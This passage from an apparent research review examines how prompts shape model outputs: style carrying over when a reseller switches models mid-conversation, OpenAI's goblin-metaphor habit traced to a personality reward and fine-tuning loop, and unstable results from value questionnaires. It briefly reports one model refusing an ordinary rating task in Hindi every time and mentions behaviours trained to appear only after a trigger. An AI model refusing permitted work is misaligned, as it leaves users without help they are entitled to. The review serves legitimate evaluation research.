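A model can also take on the style of text already in its prompt. Tian (2026) studied this in *Contagious Fingerprints* because companies that resell access to language models could start a conversation with an expensive model and quietly switch to a cheaper one.

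In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four replies of a conversation and a different model wrote the fifth. The user's first message was a request from a public collection of chat logs. A small model had written the later user messages in advance, so they didn't depend on the replies. Tian compared the fifth reply with the one the same model wrote at that point in a conversation of its own. A classifier trained on unmixed conversations estimated the probability that the earlier model had written each reply.

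Tian reports these probabilities as logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Across ten pairs of models, continuing the conversation moved the reply an average of 6.52 logits towards the earlier model. That multiplies the odds by about 680, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 40%.

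A shift of this size doesn't always change the classifier's decision, because the starting probability may be far lower than 0.1%. With a threshold that Tian set to reject about 5% of genuine replies, the classifier rejected 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Sonnet's when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, and 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure fell from 87% to 54%. When DeepSeek took over from GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure fell only from 98% to 92%.

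The earlier replies contain both content and style, and either could have caused the shift. If Sonnet tends to raise certain points, for instance, a model that follows them up may look like Sonnet. To separate the two, Tian kept the user's fifth message the same and had models paraphrase the earlier replies:

- When another model restated the earlier replies in its own words, the next reply moved back by 2.73 or 4.33 logits, depending on the paraphraser. If content alone had caused the shift, the restatement should have made little difference.
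- When the continuing model itself restated the earlier replies, the shift fell by 3.61 logits for open-weight models. This also points to style, but a model might simply respond differently to its own text.
- When a third model's style replaced the original style, the next reply moved 1.96 logits towards that third model.

The last result is the best evidence that style matters, because the new wording came from neither the earlier model nor the continuing one. But it depends on the paraphrases preserving the content. Two people checked 100 of them and estimated that between 6% and 18% of all the paraphrases lost something important. Under a stricter rule that excluded short paraphrases, the shift towards the third model fell to 1.14 logits.

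A model can imitate the style of an earlier conversation without copying its wording. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies came from the earlier conversation, and masking them left the shift in style unchanged. Formatting accounted for part of the shift, especially when a cheaper model from the same developer took over.

The effect varies a lot between models. When an open-weight model had started the conversation, open-weight models that took over moved towards it by 6.8 to 12.9 logits, Sonnet by 3.98 and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 0.21. Tian also repeated the test on four pairs of open-weight models, using real users' messages throughout. The shift remained in all four pairs but was much smaller in two, falling from 8.41 to 4.37 logits and from 8.06 to 2.35, so the scripted conversations may exaggerate the effect.

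Because these figures are averages, they fit both the mode account and the gradual reading.

### Why the results differ

Accuracy in recognising a model can be 97% in one study and 36% in another partly because the classifiers had different amounts of text. Modarres and colleagues tested the effect of text length on paraphrased answers with the surface clues removed. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle of an answer, about 27% with the last 50 words, and about 50% with the whole answer.

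An edited text may be long but contain few words that the model chose. EditLens correctly classified 46.8% of edited texts when no more than 20% of the text had changed, compared with 98.9% when 60–80% had changed. It also misclassified 41.7% of texts with corrected grammar as human writing, but less than 5% of texts with any other type of edit.

Accuracy is also higher when the training and test texts come from the same prompt condition. Sun and colleagues had this advantage when they trained and tested on paraphrases, but a classifier trained on one language and tested on another does not. Even with matched conditions, accuracy can still be low. When Tian added conversations that switch models to the training data, detection of DeepSeek after Sonnet rose from 72% to 83%, but detection of Haiku rose only from 54% to 62%. Detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data, stayed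 at 55%.

The third difference is how much wording the prompt supplies. A model that answers a one-line request for advice chooses nearly every word. A model that edits keeps part of someone else's text, which leaves fewer places for its own habits to appear. A model that continues a conversation writes every word itself but may imitate the earlier replies. The supplied text is part of the prompt condition, and it can hide or change a model's signature even when the model stays the same.

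The studies don't separate these causes completely. In the rewriting test by Modarres and colleagues, for example, the prompt supplied a passage and the classifier had also been trained on other collections of prompts. A better test would train a classifier to identify which model edited a text, and compare edits that changed the same proportion of words. Shan and colleagues have suitable material, since three models edited the same original texts.

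### Overall accuracy and individual features

A classifier can identify models accurately across a mixed collection of texts by using one clue for explanations and another for stories, so high accuracy doesn't show that any particular feature appears in every condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A opens 95% of its explanations with "Certainly" and model B 5%, and that neither ever opens a story that way. Suppose also that A names a character Elara in 95% of its stories and B in 5%, and that the name never appears in an explanation. A classifier that chooses A when it finds either clue and B otherwise is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text.

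The most important features varied by model and type of text. Lexical diversity ranked first in Shan and colleagues' pooled data, but it contributed nothing measurable for GPT-OSS-120B, where burstiness (how unevenly a text repeats its words) mattered most. For stories, lexical diversity and burstiness were the most important features, and entropy hardly mattered.

An average can also hide a condition in which recognition mostly fails. Modarres and colleagues found an average accuracy of 68.6% over five tasks, but accuracy was 95.3% for advice and 35.9% for rewriting. If 3% of the test texts had been rewrites and the rest had been an equal mix of advice, stories and explanations, the average would have been about 88%.

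A classifier's overall score therefore can't show that a particular habit appears across conditions. A model may use a favourite image mostly in one condition, as ChatGPT did with goblin metaphors under its Nerdy personality, and still be recognisable in others by its punctuation or choice of common words. To find out how widely a habit occurs, a researcher has to count it separately in each condition.

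## Goblin metaphors under ChatGPT's Nerdy personality

OpenAI made such a count in early 2026, after ChatGPT began using goblins as metaphors. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, Nerdy, added its own instructions to the system prompt. Choosing Nerdy therefore changed the prompt condition but not the model.

The main source for the case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. OpenAI has not released the underlying counts or training data, so outsiders can't check most of its figures.

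### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and, in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), promised a warmer model and a ChatGPT that was easier to customise. Users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how common either word had become. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

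Staff and users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A second internal analysis found that the creatures were especially common in answers to people who had chosen the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the part of its training that had favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Willison (2026) records that it begins "Never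 talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published with Codex's code. Wired reported on the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

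### What a test under default settings could miss

Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the overall average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other settings: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Responses under the Nerdy personality had, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as responses under any other setting.

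Suppose ChatGPT mentioned a goblin in 1 of every 1,000 responses overall, and never more than once per response. This base rate is invented, but it would imply a rate of about 2.7% under Nerdy and 0.034% elsewhere. A tester who collected 100 Nerdy responses would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one goblin, compared with about 3% for a tester who collected 100 responses under the other settings. Even if the second tester saw a goblin, they would have no reason to connect it with Nerdy, which they hadn't tested.

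Part of the 78-fold difference may come from the users, since people who choose a Nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games. The production figures come from different people asking different questions, so OpenAI would have to send the model the same questions under each personality to measure the effect of the setting alone.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality, which OpenAI had published in a chart. The last column converts each percentage into a multiple of the GPT-5.2 rate.

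| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient | Fell | Below 1 |
| Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

A test under the default personality would have found a moderate increase, and a test under Professional would have found a decrease, each correct for its own condition. The increase was larger under settings whose names suggest a more playful or informal style, which is hard to explain as random variation.

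*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the week of OpenAI's explanation, reports an outside test that missed the source of the goblins. It covers about an hour of experiments on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The author usually ran each prompt on each model ten times with no system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt. Asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all 20 times. Goblins appeared in only two of 100 answers to an invitation to talk about fantasy and adventure. The author leaned against the theory that goblins were a by-product of training on human feedback, because they should then have appeared in these tests, and slightly favoured the idea of a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

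These tests could have missed the habit for several reasons. None used the Nerdy prompt, and half used a prompt that contained the instruction against goblins. Most asked for a single word, while users had mainly reported goblins as metaphors in longer answers. Ten answers per prompt were also too few to reveal an uncommon habit reliably.

The Codex prompt also reversed GPT-5.5's answer to whether goblins are good or bad. The model answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt.

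### From a playful prompt to a general habit

OpenAI's explanation begins with the Nerdy system prompt, which described the model as a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention goblins or any other creature, so they explain the playful tone but not the goblins.

In reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, the model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used one reward signal that was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It then used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

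That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would still score higher in about half the datasets by chance. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many datasets OpenAI examined, which it doesn't say. If 76.2% means 16 out of 21, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time. If it means 160 out of 210, chance is practically ruled out.

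The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. An answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and it may have received a higher reward for that playfulness. The effect on training would be similar, because reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded answer more probable, including words that merely accompany the quality the developer wanted.

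OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To check whether the habit was spreading, it tracked goblin mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. It concluded that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training. The model uses the same parameters under every prompt, so training under one prompt can affect its answers under others.

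If goblins come from a playful mode and training makes them more common within it, the mixture formula predicts equal relative growth under the Nerdy prompt and ordinary prompts. Suppose the Nerdy prompt leads to that mode 80% of the time and an ordinary prompt 1% of the time. If the share of the mode's answers with a goblin rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate rises from 0.8% to 4% under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.05% otherwise. Both rates are five times as high, but the second is still very low. The gradual reading predicts much the same, since a small push towards the word "goblin" in every context would also multiply low rates by a similar factor.

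The figures for individual personalities are harder to fit to either reading. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions became about 40 times as frequent under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as frequent under the default setting. Legitimate mentions might explain part of this gap. If most mentions under the default setting were in answers to questions about folklore or games, a new habit would increase the total by only a small percentage. This would not explain why mentions fell under Efficient and Professional. Also, one set of figures comes from training samples and the other from users' conversations, and OpenAI doesn't reconcile them.

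The last step in OpenAI's account is a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is shown. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention them, which produces more such answers to reuse. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

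OpenAI measured the concentration of goblin mentions under Nerdy, the reward's preference for answers with creature words, the parallel rise in mentions during training, and the presence of creature words in later training data. It inferred that these formed one causal chain. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare them under ordinary prompts. A second pair could test whether the fine-tuning data reinforced the habit, by leaving the creature examples out of one copy's data. OpenAI reports neither experiment. Its explanation is still more plausible than a general internet fashion for goblins, which would not explain why the mentions were concentrated in one personality.

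*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, an outside service that compares language models, plotted GPT models' use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its own traffic and agreed that the phenomenon was real. Arena had not instructed the models to avoid such words. The plot can't confirm the cause, because only OpenAI has the rewards and the training data.

### Goblins in open-weight models

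Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a trained habit spreads in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the idea from OpenAI's case, they had a language model answer a wide range of requests and always include the word "goblin", then fine-tuned the small models on these answers. Each copy saw only one of 15 system prompts during training. The researchers then compared how often it mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others:

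narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is high when a habit occurs only under the training prompt and zero when the habit is equally common under all prompts. The average excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the habit.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. Llama's rates were 60.1% and 50.5%, a gap of 9.6 points. Training under a prompt called Playful Mentor produced a gap of 61.9 points, so the habit stayed mostly under that prompt.

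Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes behaviour under all prompts, while the effect of training under a more distant prompt is mostly limited to that prompt. They measured distance by running 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaging its internal activity, and comparing the result with the average for no system message. Across four trained behaviours, including goblin mentions and flattery, the effects of training were more limited to the training prompt when that prompt was more distant, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

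The Playful Mentor result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of OpenAI's account, in which a habit rewarded under a playful persona spreads directly to the rest of the model. It fits better with the feedback loop. If OpenAI reused goblin answers as training examples under ordinary prompts, this would resemble training under "You are a helpful assistant", which spread the habit widely, but OpenAI doesn't say which prompts it used with those answers. The comparison is also loose because Zhao and colleagues taught the word directly by example, while OpenAI's account begins with reinforcement learning in much larger models.

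Earlier training also affects how far the habit spreads. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then trained it again under a specific one. Narrowness averaged 4.8 points across three such prompts, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit that would have stayed confined to one prompt early in training may spread more easily later.

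Developers can limit the spread of a habit to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's answers when there was no system message. Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. Habits can also stay confined without a penalty, as when a developer trains a behaviour to appear only after a trigger.

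### After the Nerdy setting was gone

Withdrawing the Nerdy personality changed the prompts that GPT-5.4 received but not its parameters. If the responses that had used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the average rate of the other settings, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%. A drop in ChatGPT's total is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less likely to mention goblins when given the same prompt.

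GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet OpenAI found that it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy answers were excluded. In early March, a tester could have correctly described goblins as mainly a feature of ChatGPT's Nerdy answers, but anyone who applied that description to GPT-5.5 would have wrongly expected the goblins to disappear with the setting. A stylistic habit can begin under one prompt condition and later appear without it, so a profile that lists a model's habits by condition needs fresh tests after each round of training.

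The Codex instruction discourages creature words without retraining the model, so it can make the habit look weaker than it is. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so a tester can run the same coding tasks both ways and compare how often goblins are mentioned.

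## Value questionnaires in different formats, lengths and languages

A model's expressed values are harder to measure than its use of the word "goblin", which OpenAI could count. Researchers usually infer these values from the model's answers to questionnaires written for people, so the questionnaire's wording, answer options and language are part of the prompt condition and can affect the result.

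### From answers to values

Many studies take their questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, work, family, politics and other subjects. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. Researchers put the question and a list of labelled options in a prompt, then ask the model for the label of the option that best matches its beliefs.

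Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of turning the response into a distribution over the options:

- The token method takes the probability that the model gives to each label, such as "A", as the next token, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- The sequence method measures how improbable the model finds each complete option, such as "A. Strongly agree", and gives the less improbable options a larger share.
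- The text method samples several written answers and counts how often each option appears.

Researchers can then compare the model's distribution with the answers of people in a particular country. Shen and colleagues used this score:

alignment = 1 − EMD / (number of options − 1)

The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the amount of probability that has to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options, while a country's respondents split evenly between the first and second. Half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

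A researcher might conclude from such scores that a model's values are closer to Germany's than to Egypt's. This assumes that the model would give similar answers if asked in another reasonable way.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) was an influential early challenge to that assumption. It compared models' forced and free answers to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) cites it as showing that models answer political questions differently in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Later studies have measured the effects of smaller format changes, answer length and language.

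### One question with different answer options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or from another. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "no preference", in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others.

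Khan and colleagues designed this experiment to check the work of Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who had fitted preference scales to forced choices and concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The experiment is not an exact repetition because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting a scale.

The following example uses invented answers to show how the options and their order affect the score. The choice is between saving a person from country X and saving one from country Y. A rating of 1 means a strong preference for the option listed first, and the highest rating means a strong preference for the second. The score for X runs from 0 to 1, with 0.50 meaning no preference.

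| Scale and behaviour | Rating, X first | Rating, Y first | Score for X, X first | Score for X, Y first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, model picks the midpoint | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four points, model leans towards the first option | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Four points, model leans towards X | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A tester who always lists X first gets 0.67 from both four-point models, although only one of them favours X. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a simple tendency to choose the first option shouldn't explain their ranking of countries.

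The two formats support different conclusions, and neither shows what GPT-4o would do with a real decision. The forced ranking may come from slight leanings that the model expresses only when it has to choose. But choosing the midpoint doesn't prove indifference, since a model could have learned in post-training to do so for any sensitive comparison.

If the prompt allows refusals, the researcher also has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model declines to choose in 90 of 100 answers, picks X in 8 and Y in 2. Leaving out the refusals gives X 80% of the choices, which could suggest a strong preference. Shen and colleagues instead divide any answer without a valid option equally among the options, which would give X 53% and could suggest almost no preference.

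### Order, labels and wording

Khan and colleagues also gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and, in a separate test, asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because the researchers used a temperature of zero and averaged three runs.

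Comparing the shifts with differences between countries may make them sound larger than they are. People within a country often differ by much more than national averages do, so a shift larger than the typical gap between countries could still be small compared with the gap between two people in the same country.

In a less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then judged 600 pairs. Asking them for a short explanation as well as a rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77) but almost none on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy; 0.015).

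Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant made a statistically significant difference to the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues call these role changes trivial. But an applicant and an employer want different things from a cover letter, so it may be reasonable for the ratings to differ.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a better scoring method would make the results stable. They gave ten models of different sizes 206 questions from the World Values Survey, varied the instructions, the order of the options and their labels, and compared three scoring methods. All three gave unstable results, though the sequence method was the most stable on average. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones.

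Some models tend to produce the label "A" with a space before it, which is a different token from "A" alone. In some cases, scoring one token instead of the other changed more than half of the final answers.

A model that gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated can still be very sensitive to wording. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models 40 descriptions of people and asked how similar the model was to each, on a six-point scale. Mistral-7B answered each question the same way in all ten repeats, but after minor changes to the prompts, its answers matched the originals only 20.5% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from choosing at random.

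Du and colleagues also used scenarios with two options. When they swapped the content of the options, Llama-3-8B chose the same value in 33% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The model tended to pick the second option in both versions, so its apparent values partly reflected the order of the options.

### Other topics and other cultures

Researchers often infer a model's general outlook from a few topics. To test this practice, Khan and colleagues had the five models answer a 24-question survey as a typical person from each of 65 countries, with each model covering 13 countries. The survey measures six cultural dimensions, including individualism and power distance. The researchers grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then using every smaller subset.

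The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the groupings agree, with about 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more. Some of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six dimensions uses most of the same data as one based on all six.

Survey data from real people showed a similar pattern, so this difficulty is not specific to models. The test is only indirect evidence about the models' default answers, because the models were imitating people from particular countries. It is still a reason not to infer a model's answers about religion from its answers about work.

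Khan and colleagues then compared the models' imitations with the real answers of people in 15 countries. With a simple instruction to answer as someone from a given country, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt with worked examples reduced this ratio to 1.94, so on this measure another country's answers were still closer to a country's own than the model's imitation was.

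Part of the gap may arise because a national figure summarises many people's answers and so tends towards the middle of the scale, while a model's single answer has to be one of four points.

Shen and colleagues got a more encouraging result by measuring improvement instead of closeness to the target. Naming a country in the prompt moved the models' answers towards those of its people in nearly every combination of model and scoring method. The two results are compatible because a prompt can move answers in the right direction and still leave them far from the target. The effect also depends on the measurement. For some models, including Llama-3.1-70B, naming a country changed the underlying probabilities more than it changed the written answers.

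### Short choices and long arguments

Users often ask chatbots for advice or arguments, while most questionnaires ask for a single-letter answer. Nair and Wang tested whether short and long answers express the same values. They tested base and post-trained versions of five small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection.

In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. The collection links disclosure with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with values such as privacy and independence. It covers 301 values.

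For the short answers, a model chose one of the two actions. Nair and Wang then treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and used TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, to estimate how strongly the model favors each value. If a model keeps choosing actions linked with honesty, whatever other values are involved, the rating for honesty rises.

For the long answers, the researchers asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values that the model preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. Each value's score depended on how early it first appeared:

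preference = −average of (position of first appearance / number of arguments)

For example, if honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the sixth of ten in another, its score is −(0.2 + 0.6)/2, or −0.4. A score closer to zero means the value tends to appear earlier.

The preferences inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Post-training improved the agreement somewhat. But the two tests differed in method as well as length, since one inferred preferences from choices between actions and the other from the order of arguments.

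The comparisons between long answers are better evidence about length because those answers were all scored the same way. Preferences based on 5 arguments agreed less with those based on 10 or 20 than the 10- and 20-argument preferences agreed with each other. However, a list of 5 arguments has room for fewer values, so its scores are probably noisier.

Noise matters here because it weakens correlations even when the underlying preferences agree. In the standard formula,

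observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where A and B are the two tests and reliability is the correlation expected between two repeats of the same test. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.4. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each dilemma at a temperature of 0.9 and found low consistency between repeats for one model, OLMo-7B. They suggest that this may explain why its long answers agreed so poorly with its short ones.

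Repeated long answers were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for 63 survey questions on public issues such as crime, health and automation.

### The same questions in eight languages

Changing the language of a question also changes a model's answers, but a poor translation could have the same effect. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) reduces this risk by using human translations from the European Values Study. It tests whether a model is a "polyglot", which gives the same answer in every language, or a "multitude", which behaves like a collection of models with different values, one for each language.

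The researchers tested 32 open-weight models on 10 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Combining the eight languages with every possible order of the five answer options, two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt gave 5,760 versions of each question. Only seven models gave their most common answer in more than 40% of the versions on average, where chance was 20%. These seven then answered another 14 questions.

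To separate the effect of language from other variation, Labat and colleagues calculated mutual information:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H(R) is the entropy of all the answers to a question, grouped into agree, neutral and disagree. H(R | L) is the average entropy within a single language. The difference is how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer.

If a model always agrees with a statement in four of eight languages and always disagrees in the other four, the total entropy of its answers is 1 bit, the entropy within each language is 0, and the mutual information between answer and language is 1 bit. For a second model that agrees half the time in every language, the total entropy is also 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0. Both models agree half the time overall, but only the first model's answers depend on language.

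The table gives averages for the seven models and, as an example, Qwen2.5-72B's most common answer in each language. The highest possible uncertainty is about 1.58 bits.

| Statement | Total uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty removed by knowing the language (bits) | Qwen2.5-72B: languages with agree / neutral / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 1.31 | 0.56 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
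| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 1.24 | 0.43 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Work should always come first | 1.34 | 0.39 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1.36 | 0.38 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0 / 0 / 8 |

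Answers about work and family duties varied most between languages. Answers about equal treatment and pollution hardly changed, and the seven models almost always agreed on them. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training for harmlessness may have made the answers consistent on questions that invite discrimination or harm to the environment, but they did not test this.

The stable answers held under all the changes, not just changes of language. For the statement about men's right to jobs, language accounted for 0.12 of the 0.32 bits of uncertainty, a larger proportion than for the statement that work should come first. By contrast, for the statement that many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated, language accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.34 bits. Most of that variation occurred within each language, so it is better evidence of unreliable measurement than of a difference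 between languages.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language is more informative about the answer than option order, but this depends on how they adjust the figures. Before adjustment, order removed more uncertainty about the answer than language did in four of the seven models. They adjusted for the number of possible values because a variable with 120 values can look informative by chance, but the adjustment also automatically lowers such a variable's score. Both language and order clearly matter more than the type of label or the end of the prompt.

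An informal test in 2026 found similar effects in newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company were asked in four languages to rate how important and positive various topics are for society, from 0 to 100. Each average came from 20 samples. Arabic prompts generally lowered scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised them for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. The smaller Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, refused to answer in Hindi all 20 times.

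The test's author warned that translation doesn't preserve meaning perfectly, that a single number simplifies a judgement, and that the test covered few topics and languages. The results therefore don't prove a coherent set of values for each language. They suggest that the answers about homosexual parents that were stable across eight European languages may not hold in Arabic, although the two tests asked different questions.

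If a model had a response mode for each language, with its own coherent set of values, its answers to several questions would change together when the language changed. Labat and colleagues analysed each question separately, so their results show that language affects particular answers, but not that it switches the model from one set of values to another.

### Unreliable measurement or values that depend on context

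One interpretation of these results is that the questionnaires are unreliable, either because they measure a model's stable expressed values badly or because the model has no consistent values to measure. Khan and colleagues favour this interpretation and argue that models largely construct their answers in response to the test's format. If they are right, answers should depend on details unrelated to values, such as which option comes first. If the model does have stable values, averaging over many formats should reveal them.

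The other interpretation is that expressed values depend on context, so a model may favour different values in different languages or situations. If so, differences between contexts should remain after averaging over option order and wording, and they should make sense given the context. A value profile measured in one context should also predict the model's choices in that context better than a profile measured in another.

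To support the second interpretation, an effect has to be repeatable and follow from the meaning of the context. Llama-3-8B's preference for the second option is highly regular, but it has nothing to do with values.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict how it judges actions. In one scenario, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The model gave one rating to agreeing and preparing a room, and another to suggesting a nearby assisted living facility. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's answers about the importance of family.

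The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3 in most cases, and about 0.4 for two Qwen models with the text method. Both interpretations can explain such weak correlations, because noisy questionnaires would predict little, and so would accurate ones if the scenarios brought out different values. Repeating the questionnaire within each scenario would help show which explanation is right.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for the influence of context. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in each of 625 situations. The situations combined four factors (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels of pressure. They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

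Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most across the situations, while universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) hardly changed. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Under high pressure, scores for achievement, hedonism and stimulation fell markedly.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted equations that predict the value scores from the situation. Allowing the effect of pressure to vary with its level improved the fit for all ten values. Equations that also included whether the model reasoned before answering explained an average of 60% of the variation in scores. Noise alone would not produce such a regular pattern, and lower scores for pleasure and excitement under pressure are a plausible response to the situations.

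Reasoning made the models' answers about 10–14% less sensitive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more sensitive to risk. A questionnaire that requires an immediate answer may therefore produce different results from one that lets the model reason first.

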